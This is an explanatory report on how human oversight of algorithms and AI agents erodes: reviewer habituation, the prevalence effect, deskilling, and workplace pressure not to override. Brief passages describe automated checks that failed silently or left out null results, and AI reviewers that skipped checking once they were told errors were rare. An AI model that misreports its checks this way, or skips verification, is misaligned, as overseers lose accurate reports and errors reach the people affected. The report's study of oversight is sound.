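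Final review may become a habit too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes that need approval before joining a project) in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

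The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, but they found that approval rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. This is some evidence against the explanation, since better code should also get more approvals from new reviewers. Habit is therefore plausible but not proven. An approval rate of 37% is also far below 97%, and it means that even the later reviewers withheld approval most of the time.

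Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing may also get harder, because people who rely on agents for long periods lose the skills needed for oversight. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study described a related problem, saying that his understanding of code he had not written was "very surface level" and that even changing a font size had taken him quite a bit of time.

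But a person may not need to read code to have some control over it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without formal software training who used coding agents to build and run software for a healthcare practice. She approved each approach before an agent built it, kept the agents from accessing real patient data, tested changes in a private version and approved every release. She also decided which lessons from past failures became lasting instructions for the agents, and a count of refused commands would reflect almost none of this control.

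Her arrangement worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. For backups and audits she depended on automated checks, and some of those failed without her knowing. One audit stopped running but reported no failure. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. A monitor flagged a long-running job as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. She stopped assuming a test worked just because it passed, and began recreating known failures to see whether the tests would catch them.

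## What does a falling intervention rate reveal?

An invented agency sees its override rate fall from 16.8% to 2.6% over two years. Managers credit a better tool, while critics suspect that the reviewers have stopped reading. In the first year, 200 of every 1,000 drafts were wrong, and reviewers overrode 160 of those and 8 correct ones. Two years later they override 26 of every 1,000, and either explanation could produce that number:

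| | First year | Later, if the tool improved | Later, if reviewers stopped looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 160 | 16 | 18 |
| Correct drafts overridden | 8 | about 10 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 168 | 26 | 26 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 9% |
| Errors let through | 40 | 4 | 182 |

The intervention rate may have fallen because the tool improved, so reviewers who are as careful as ever have less to correct. It may also have fallen because the reviewers stopped looking, in which case more than four times as many errors get through as before.

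As with Ana and Dev, auditing only the overrides would hide the difference, because 62% of them were correct with the better tool and 69% were correct with the inattentive reviewers.

### Seven possible causes

A better tool and less attention are only two of the possible explanations, and several can be true at once. Each calls for a different check:

| Cause of the fall | What would point to it |
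|---|---|
| Better outputs | On a saved set of old cases, today's tool makes fewer errors than the old one did |
| Easier cases | On the saved set, today's tool makes as many errors as before, but it makes fewer on new cases |
| Less attention | Reviewers catch errors again when someone asks them to check a batch carefully |
| Lost skill | Reviewers miss errors even with plenty of time, and their work without the tool has got worse |
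| Pressure | In confidence, reviewers point out errors in drafts they approved |
| Changed counting | The fall disappears when analysts apply one definition to both years |
| Control moved to another stage | People correct more before or after this stage, and no more errors reach the final decisions |

Better outputs and easier cases both reduce the number of wrong drafts, so an audit of only recent work cannot distinguish between them. The difference matters because hard cases may come back. If an agency sent its most complicated appeals to another team for a year, overrides would fall, then rise again when those appeals returned.

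Attention, skill and pressure all affect the catch rate, but they need different remedies. Extra time helps a rushed reviewer but does little for one who no longer knows what a bad ruling looks like. A reviewer who sees the error and signs anyway needs a manager who will accept the override. Reviewers can also change how they exercise control without losing it, which may be what happened when experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically and interrupted more often.

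### The prevalence effect

A better tool makes errors rarer, which can make people worse at catching those that remain. Psychologists have studied this with visual search tasks, in which people report whether a display contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and people went from missing 7% of the targets to missing 30%. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

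At those rates, people viewing 1,000 displays would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. They miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, but they are much more likely to miss each one. Similarly, an agency with a very accurate tool could issue fewer bad rulings than before even as its reviewers became less likely to catch any particular one.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of the effect have mostly found that people's cut-off moves while their ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same. People want more evidence before they report a target and may also give up searching sooner, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. The inattentive reviewers in the example don't fit this pattern, because they reject as many correct drafts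 as before and their d′, a measure of their ability to tell good drafts from bad, falls from 3.2 to 1.0.

*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. The researchers had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. People's reports of their own thoughts are imperfect evidence, but if this explanation is right, boredom causes much of the problem.

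The effect may not apply to someone reading benefit rulings. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers seldom get that feedback. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start counting doubtful examples when clear ones become rare. A reviewer who did this would reject more correct drafts as the tool improved, so the override rate would fall less than the error rate.

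However, Dewis and colleagues found the usual low-prevalence effect without giving any feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, so experience doesn't seem to protect people from it.

Some kinds of error can also be rare even where errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A referee might therefore catch most wrong citations, which turn up every week, but miss the one draft a year that relies on another worker's file. The override rate would be almost the same whether or not the referee caught that draft.

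The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. People found more of the rare targets only when the researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

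### When checking less is rational

People who check less as errors become rarer may simply be using their time well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone checking an AI's draft for a single error. Each extra minute of checking has some chance of finding the error, and finding it saves the time that someone would otherwise spend undoing the damage. Checking is worth starting only if the tool's error rate is above a break-even point:

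break-even error rate = minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes to undo it later − minutes to fix it now)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to fix now and 600 to undo later. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If the tool is wrong less often than that, checking costs more time than it saves. Above that rate, the best amount of checking is:

checking time = minutes to find an error × ln(error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

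If 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, the model gives a review time of 16 minutes per draft and a catch rate of 96%. If 20 are wrong, it gives about 4 minutes and 58%. In both cases, eight or nine errors per 1,000 drafts get through. So the override rate and the catch rate can both fall a long way while the reviewer follows the model exactly.

That conclusion depends on who loses time to the mistakes. The 600 minutes may be lost by someone other than the reviewer, such as a claimant who has to appeal again. A reviewer who counts only a tenth of that time has a break-even rate of 10%, and would not check at all if the tool were wrong 9% of the time. This may be rational for the reviewer, but it is bad for the claimant. Some harms, such as an eviction while the appeal is pending, are also hard to express in minutes.

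Checking less is also a mistake if the reviewer underestimates the error rate. Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 2% are. The reviewer spends 4 minutes on each draft instead of 16 and misses 85 errors per 1,000. After accounting for those errors, the shorter check results in a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. These figures assume that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error, which is optimistic for a document that the tool never read.

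Lijo tested how a wrong belief about the error rate affects AI reviewers, which may not behave like people. The reviewers were given financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewers checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the AI called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

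An organization can learn the error rate only by checking. To be 95% confident that errors are below 0.85%, it would need to audit about 350 drafts of the same kind in a row and find no errors. A fall in overrides cannot substitute for that audit, because reviewers who have stopped checking will also report few errors. If a software update later makes the tool worse, their override rate may stay low.

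### Do people lose the skill to intervene?

A reviewer who relies on a tool for years might become unable to do the work alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems highlight suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still needs the skill to find growths that the system doesn't mark. An override log would not include a growth that both the doctor and the system missed.

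*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

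This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by making doctors tired or rushed. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

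Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as we would expect if those centres' earlier results were partly luck. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the later months, compared with 28.4% before they had the AI. That gap could be chance. If it isn't, either relying on the AI reduced detection by more than the AI's help increased it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

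If the fall was real, it may have come from a change of habit. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and Osmani doubts that they could have lost skill in three months. In a 2025 letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the task when a tool reliably takes over one part. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work without it. Budzyń and colleagues said in a published reply that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

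Later studies have not found the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI did not fall. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. But an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

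Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raise a different worry about the Japanese data. Doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, which could mean that the AI drew their attention to trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. It argues that the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too large for the AI to have made much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the study didn't measure.

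*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but the change was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice over the roughly two years of the trial, which could hide some harm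 from the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This might explain why the two studies' results differ, but the Japanese doctors also alternated between using AI and working without it, and their performance did not decline.

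Together, these studies give only weak evidence that doctors lose this skill. But the Polish and Japanese doctors continued to do many examinations without AI, which may have kept them in practice. A Nevada referee whose tool drafts every ruling would get no such practice, so the reassuring results may not apply.

### Auditing errors alongside the trend

An agency can learn much more from a falling override rate if it also audits the tool's drafts before review and the drafts that reviewers accept. In the example, a check of 200 accepted drafts would find about one error if the tool had improved and about 37 if the reviewers had stopped looking, so even a small audit would show which had happened.

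If the error rate has stayed at 20% while overrides have fallen to 2.6%, reviewers now catch at most 13% of errors. They rejected only 8 good drafts in the first year, so a drop in those rejections can explain at most 8 of the 142 lost overrides. At least 134 must have been errors that reviewers used to catch. A stable error rate and a large enough fall in overrides can prove that review has got worse, whether the cause is boredom, lost skill or pressure.

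If the error rate has fallen to 2%, the trend fits a better tool or easier cases, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewers catch errors. In 1,000 drafts, they might be catching 16 of the 20 remaining errors and rejecting 10 correct drafts, or catching 4 and rejecting 22. The override rate is 2.6% in both cases. A sample of 200 accepted drafts would contain about one error in the first case and three in the second, and that difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 8 and 33, a clear difference, but would take ten times as much auditing.

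As the tool improves, it takes more work to find out whether anyone is still checking it. An agency whose audits show errors falling from 20% to 2% can fairly say that fewer bad rulings go out, but it needs separate evidence about its referees to say that they would catch the next bad ruling.

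## How do organizations discourage people from departing from an algorithm's output?

A reviewer can spot a likely error and approve it anyway, because rejecting it would mean extra paperwork or an awkward meeting with a manager. A simple rule describes the choice. A reviewer who considers only their own costs will override an output when:

believed chance that the output is wrong × personal cost of letting an error through > personal cost of departing

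Suppose the burden on a reviewer is 100, in any units, for letting an error through and 5 for overriding the algorithm, which takes a few clicks. The reviewer will override any output that seems more than 5% likely to be wrong. If the organization then requires a form and a supervisor's approval, raising the burden of overriding to 60, the reviewer will override only when more than 60% sure the output is wrong, even though their judgement is as good as before.

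An organization can also raise this threshold by reducing the downside of a missed error for the reviewer. If the downside of departing is still 5, but everyone blames the software when a bad output gets through, the downside of a missed error might be only 10, which puts the threshold at 50%.

The hypothetical office below shows how much this can matter. It produces 1,000 drafts, and its reviewer estimates the chance of error accurately, so of the drafts the reviewer considers 30% likely to be wrong, 30% are wrong.

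| How likely the draft seems to be wrong | Drafts | Actually wrong | Overridden if departing costs 5? | Overridden if departing costs 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | No | No |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | Yes | No |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | Yes | Yes |

When an organization makes it harder to depart from the algorithm's output, the override rate falls from 40% to 4%, and the share of the algorithm's errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 26%. But the share of overrides that are right rises from 28% to 80%, because reviewers now act only on the most obvious errors. An organization that audited only its overrides would therefore think its reviewers had improved.

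### Targets at naviHealth

naviHealth manages the care of older Americans after they leave hospital, on behalf of private Medicare insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of those insurers, bought it in 2020. Its tool nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and estimates when the patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in a 2023 series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints.

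One of their cases was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The tool estimated that she would be ready to go home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate in arguing that she no longer qualified for care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative."

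naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The STAT team's award entry, Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes employees under pressure to follow the projections almost exactly or be fired.

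Suppose a case manager has 100 patients whose projected stays average 17 days, or 1,700 days in total. If the target applies to the whole group, a 3% margin allows 51 extra days, enough for three patients to each stay twice as long as projected. The narrower 1% margin allows only one such patient, unless other patients leave early.

UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only physicians can deny coverage, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve more care but cannot deny it, and they refer cases to a physician when unsure. The company had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians when it filed the document.

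The estimates could influence who loses coverage even if physicians never looked at them. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care, but ultimately set the schedule themselves. A coordinator with a 1% target would have a reason to refer a patient to a physician near the projected date instead of approving another week. The company's records would show that a physician made every denial. Because officially nobody was following nH Predict, the records would contain no overrides of it.

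STAT's reporters also found that when employees argued for more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. That conflicts with UnitedHealth's account, and a court has not yet decided which account is right. Walter's case does not settle the question, because it dates from 2019 and she had a different insurer.

Patients' families sued in 2023. Their remaining legal claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court had not ruled on whether nH Predict made coverage decisions, and the two sides were still arguing over pretrial matters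 in August (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but the increase could be partly or wholly due to hiring a company whose job was to manage care more tightly, rather than to the tool. The records on pay and discipline should help, because they could show what happened to coordinators whose patients stayed too long.

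### Paperwork at the Home Office and Polish job centres

Departing from an algorithm's output can be more burdensome for officials than following it, even when nobody sets them a target. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations on deportations and bail conditions, according to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*.

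Officials must explain why they reject one of IPIC's recommendations, but not why they accept one. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance.

The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages them to reject any that are inappropriate. This differs from what STAT reported at naviHealth. But Privacy International points to case backlogs and "punishing targets", and a target for the number of cases completed could indirectly discourage rejections, because explaining them takes time. If an official has to get through 50 recommendations in a day and each rejection takes six minutes to explain, rejecting ten of them uses up an hour.

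Asking people to explain why they rejected a recommendation may stop them from doing so on a whim, and it could help developers find faults in the tool. The Home Office could keep both benefits and reduce the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that job-centre clerks in Poland changed the category an algorithm gave an unemployed person in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If at least 5% of the categories were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of the errors.

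According to GISWatch, clerks asked each person a set of questions on a computer, and the system scored each answer from 0 to 8. The total determined which of the three categories the person was put in. HIIG, a German research institute, reports that a third of people were in the third category and only 2% in the first. It also reports that the rules made categories difficult to change.

Panoptykon's explanations for the low override rate included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The first two make overriding harder or riskier for the clerk, while the third makes the clerk less likely to think the category is wrong. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the labour ministry also refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled in 2016 that it had to. That secrecy would have made it harder for a clerk to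 argue that a particular score was mistaken.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, group the influences on the clerks into four kinds: policy, the organization, professional norms and the technology. Earlier research had focused on the mental limitations that lead people to trust machines too much. If workplace pressure explains much of the low override rate, training clerks to be more sceptical would not have raised it much.

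The clerks could also have influenced the score through the interviews they conducted. A clerk who thought someone needed more help could have interpreted an ambiguous answer generously before the system calculated the score, and an override count would not include that.

### Who gets the blame

Some hospital staff risk discipline if they wrongly override an alert. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, whose patient triggered an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was mistaken because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. The hospital's rules required nurses to follow a protocol after such an alert. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but might face discipline if she was wrong. Beebe followed the protocol and drew the patient's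 blood.

The hospital's rule may be sensible, since sepsis can kill quickly and a blood test is usually a small burden. But Beebe's compliance is weak evidence that she agreed with the alert. The doctors in Seoul, who overrode 93% of the drug warnings that researchers sampled, could dismiss a warning just by carrying on. Nurses and doctors may follow alerts at very different rates partly because their employers attach different consequences to ignoring them.

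Albright's study of bail in Kentucky gives the best evidence that a recommendation can change a decision by changing who gets the blame. Before June 2011, a court officer telephoned a judge about each new defendant and could mention whether a scoring tool rated the person's risk as low, moderate or high. A law then recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The tool calculated risk the same way before and after the law.

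In Albright's model, judges worry about their reputations. If a judge asks for no money and the defendant commits a new crime, the decision looks like a mistake. If the judge demands money and the defendant stays in jail because they can't pay, nobody can tell whether jail was necessary. The judge therefore demands money when:

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

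Suppose the right-hand side comes to 20 and the blame for misconduct is 100. The judge will demand money from anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 20%. If the judge can point to the legislature's recommendation and the blame falls to 60, the threshold rises to 33%. The judge may then release more people even if the predictions of their behaviour stay the same.

Under the new law, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Because the risk levels were already available before the law, this suggests that the recommendations did more than inform judges about risk.

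The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been seeing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and that most of the effect remains after adjusting for the other cases. She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see that these people were low-risk without a label, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

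These checks make it likely that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but the data do not measure blame directly. Judges may instead have complied because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail had been inconsistent with a risk assessment. Judges facing re-election also became more likely to follow advice to detain people, which is consistent with her explanation.

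Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, but a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. They still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Yet the recommendation had produced about a third of their lenient decisions in those cases (15 of every 46), so the override rate alone might wrongly suggest that the judges were ignoring it.

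### Overrides and race in Kentucky

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races similarly. Afterwards, white defendants in those categories were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to get lenient bail, although the recommendation was the same for both.

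Most of the racial gap in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, not from individual judges overriding the recommendation more often for Black defendants. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less after the law, for defendants of both races.

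One possible reason is that judges in racially mixed places expect a lenient recommendation to give them less political protection. But these places also differ in other ways, and the relationship loses statistical significance once Albright accounts for whether a county is rural. Whatever the cause, auditors who check each judge's overrides separately could find little sign of unequal treatment and miss a large statewide gap.

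### The case for limiting overrides

Kentucky also shows why an organization might want to limit overrides. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Banning overrides would therefore have narrowed the gap, though it would have kept any unfairness in the scores, which depend heavily on criminal records.

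Overrides can also make a person's treatment depend on which judge they get. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools' recommendations, and that the reforms, which aimed to jail fewer low-risk people, had little or no effect on incarceration rates. When legislators adopt a tool to change judges' decisions, unrestricted overrides can leave those decisions largely unchanged.

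Discouraging overrides can also make decisions more accurate. About 90% of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the software. The invented office has the same problem if every draft either grants or denies benefits. With no reviewer, 124 decisions would be wrong. A reviewer who overrides whenever a draft seems more than 5% likely to be wrong misses 12 errors but spoils 288 correct drafts, so 300 decisions end up wrong. If departing costs 60, only 100 decisions end up wrong. This improves the office's decisions overall, even though it lets far more of the tool's errors through.

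That result depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct draft. The total harm is then 408 when the burden of departing from the draft is 5 and 928 when it is 60, so the lower burden is much better. The harms are probably this unequal for a patient who can't yet walk to the bathroom, since going home too early is far worse than spending a few unnecessary days in a nursing home. An organization that wants good decisions should set the burden on its reviewers according to the harm to the people affected, but an insurer that saves money on every shorter stay has a reason not to.

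One approach is to set an explicit limit on overrides, as in juvenile detention. When police bring in a young person, staff use a scoring instrument to help decide whether to detain them until their hearing. Staff can override the result, but the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a charity that promotes these instruments to reduce unnecessary detention, has advised keeping overrides to roughly 15% to 20% at most. If staff could detain anyone they felt uneasy about, the instrument would change very little.

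A ceiling like this leaves far more room for exceptions than a 1% target, but it still limits how many errors people can correct. If the instrument were wrong in 25% of cases, even staff who spotted every error could correct only 60% of them under a 15% ceiling. The limit also applies however strong the reasons for an override are. Someone who has nearly used up the month's allowance may let an obvious error through, or may save their remaining overrides for cases that never arrive.

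Organizations would do better to treat the ceiling as a trigger for investigation. If overrides exceeded 15%, a supervisor could read the cases and find out whether staff were being too cautious or the instrument was missing something. Staff could then override a bad result without worrying about the total, provided the supervisor was willing to conclude that the instrument was at fault.

### Signs of pressure

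An outsider can look for pressure to follow an algorithm without judging whether any particular decision was right. The easiest place to start is the software, where an inspector could accept the recommendation in one test case, reject it in another, and count the screens, minutes and signatures each takes. An organization could also require an explanation for acceptances and rejections alike in some randomly selected cases. If people reject more recommendations in those cases, the unequal paperwork was probably discouraging them.

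Targets may appear in performance reviews, bonus schemes or a manager's dashboard. Their effects can also be visible in the results. If nH Predict were only a planning guide, we would expect patients' stays to end on a wide range of days around the projected date, because people recover at different speeds. A sharp cluster of payment denials on or just after that date would suggest that staff were working towards the projection, but would not prove it, because UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews, and coverage can end at a review. An inspector would need to compare staff who had the target with staff who did not, or the same staff before and after the margin narrowed.

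Written policies are weaker evidence, whether they encourage overrides or forbid them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites several studies in which court staff had mixed opinions about risk scores, and some used them far more than others. A policy that encourages staff to reject bad recommendations means little if their managers question every rejection. Confidential interviews would help, especially with former staff, who no longer fear for their jobs.

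An inspector could use disciplinary records to compare what happened to employees who approved a bad output with what happened to employees who rejected a good one. If only the second group received warnings, lost bonuses or had to defend themselves in meetings, approving is the safest choice for an employee, however strongly they suspect an error.

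## Can someone who almost never intervenes still be in control?

A driving instructor has a second brake pedal, and with a good pupil she may go a whole lesson without touching it. If she watched the road throughout and would have braked for a child who ran out, most people would say she had the car under control. An instructor who slept through the same lesson would have the same record of zero interventions. The attentive instructor had dispositional control, meaning she was able and ready to intervene if needed. Exercised control is control shown by actual interventions, and neither instructor made any.

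An organization with a low override rate can use this distinction to argue that its reviewers seldom reject anything but would do so if something were wrong. This is sometimes true, and when it is, the low rate is no reason to doubt that people are in control.

### Power and its use

The philosopher Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), called the mistake of equating a power with its use the "exercise fallacy". Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase in bubble wrap, which is still fragile. Similarly, a person who can speak French keeps that ability while silent. Anyone who concludes from a low override rate alone that reviewers have no control commits this fallacy. But a low rate doesn't show that they have control either. A steel bowl in bubble wrap stays unbroken just as the vase does, and reviewers without control could have the same low override rate as reviewers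 with it.

The idea that someone can have power without using it is very old. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes a Roman view that a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master gave. A master who never gave an order could still give one, so counting his orders would badly understate his power.

Oversight requires that a benefits referee would reject a draft if it were wrong. A working "reject" button establishes only that a rejection would go through if she tried to make one. This would count as an ability under a proposal Vetter discusses, that having an ability means being disposed to do something when one tries. But that condition is too weak for oversight, because it can hold even when a person doesn't or can't try. Philosophers give the example of a comatose patient who would move an arm if he tried, but who cannot try. The safety driver in Tempe had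 a brake but did not try to use it in time.

A referee can have dispositional control without catching every error, just as a good golfer can miss a putt because of a gust of wind and still be able to putt. This kind of control comes in degrees, and the natural measure of it for a reviewer is the share of errors they catch, including errors that haven't happened yet but that they would catch if they occurred.

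Whether someone who rarely intervenes is in control also depends on the circumstances. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, uses Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness, which is roughly the difference between what people can do in general and what they can do in their situation. A referee with legal training has the ability to spot a wrong citation, but she may not be able to when 30 drafts are due by five o'clock. Dowding adds that we have to define a disposition by the conditions under which it holds, as a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature. The claim "Our referees can catch bad drafts" is therefore incomplete until the agency says how many drafts, in how much time and with which documents.

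### Getting the right result by luck

People can get what they want without having any power over the outcome. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses how the political theorist Brian Barry defines luck and decisiveness. Your luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try.

Suppose a reviewer wants every ruling to be correct, and the tool is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who signs everything unread has luck of 95% and decisiveness of zero. Ana, the careful reviewer from the earlier example, has the same luck, but her checking raises the share of correct rulings to 99%, so her decisiveness is 4 percentage points. This small difference may understate her power, because Barry measures power by how much opposition a person could overcome. For a reviewer, that depends on what would happen if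 the tool got worse. If its error rate rose to 20% and Ana stayed as accurate as before, about 976 of every 1,000 rulings in her office would be correct, compared with 800 in the office where nobody reads the drafts.

Lukes and Haglund warn against attributing too much to luck. Dowding had earlier argued that capitalists often get the policies they want without having to act, because society's structure favours them. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians depend on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain them just by carrying on as normal. They add that inaction can even be a sign of power, as when the US declined to ratify the Kyoto climate treaty. They count a failure to act as an exercise of power only if the person could have acted and we could hold them responsible for not doing so. A referee who reads a draft, finds it sound and leaves it alone would meet that standard, provided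 they could have rejected it.

### A power on standby

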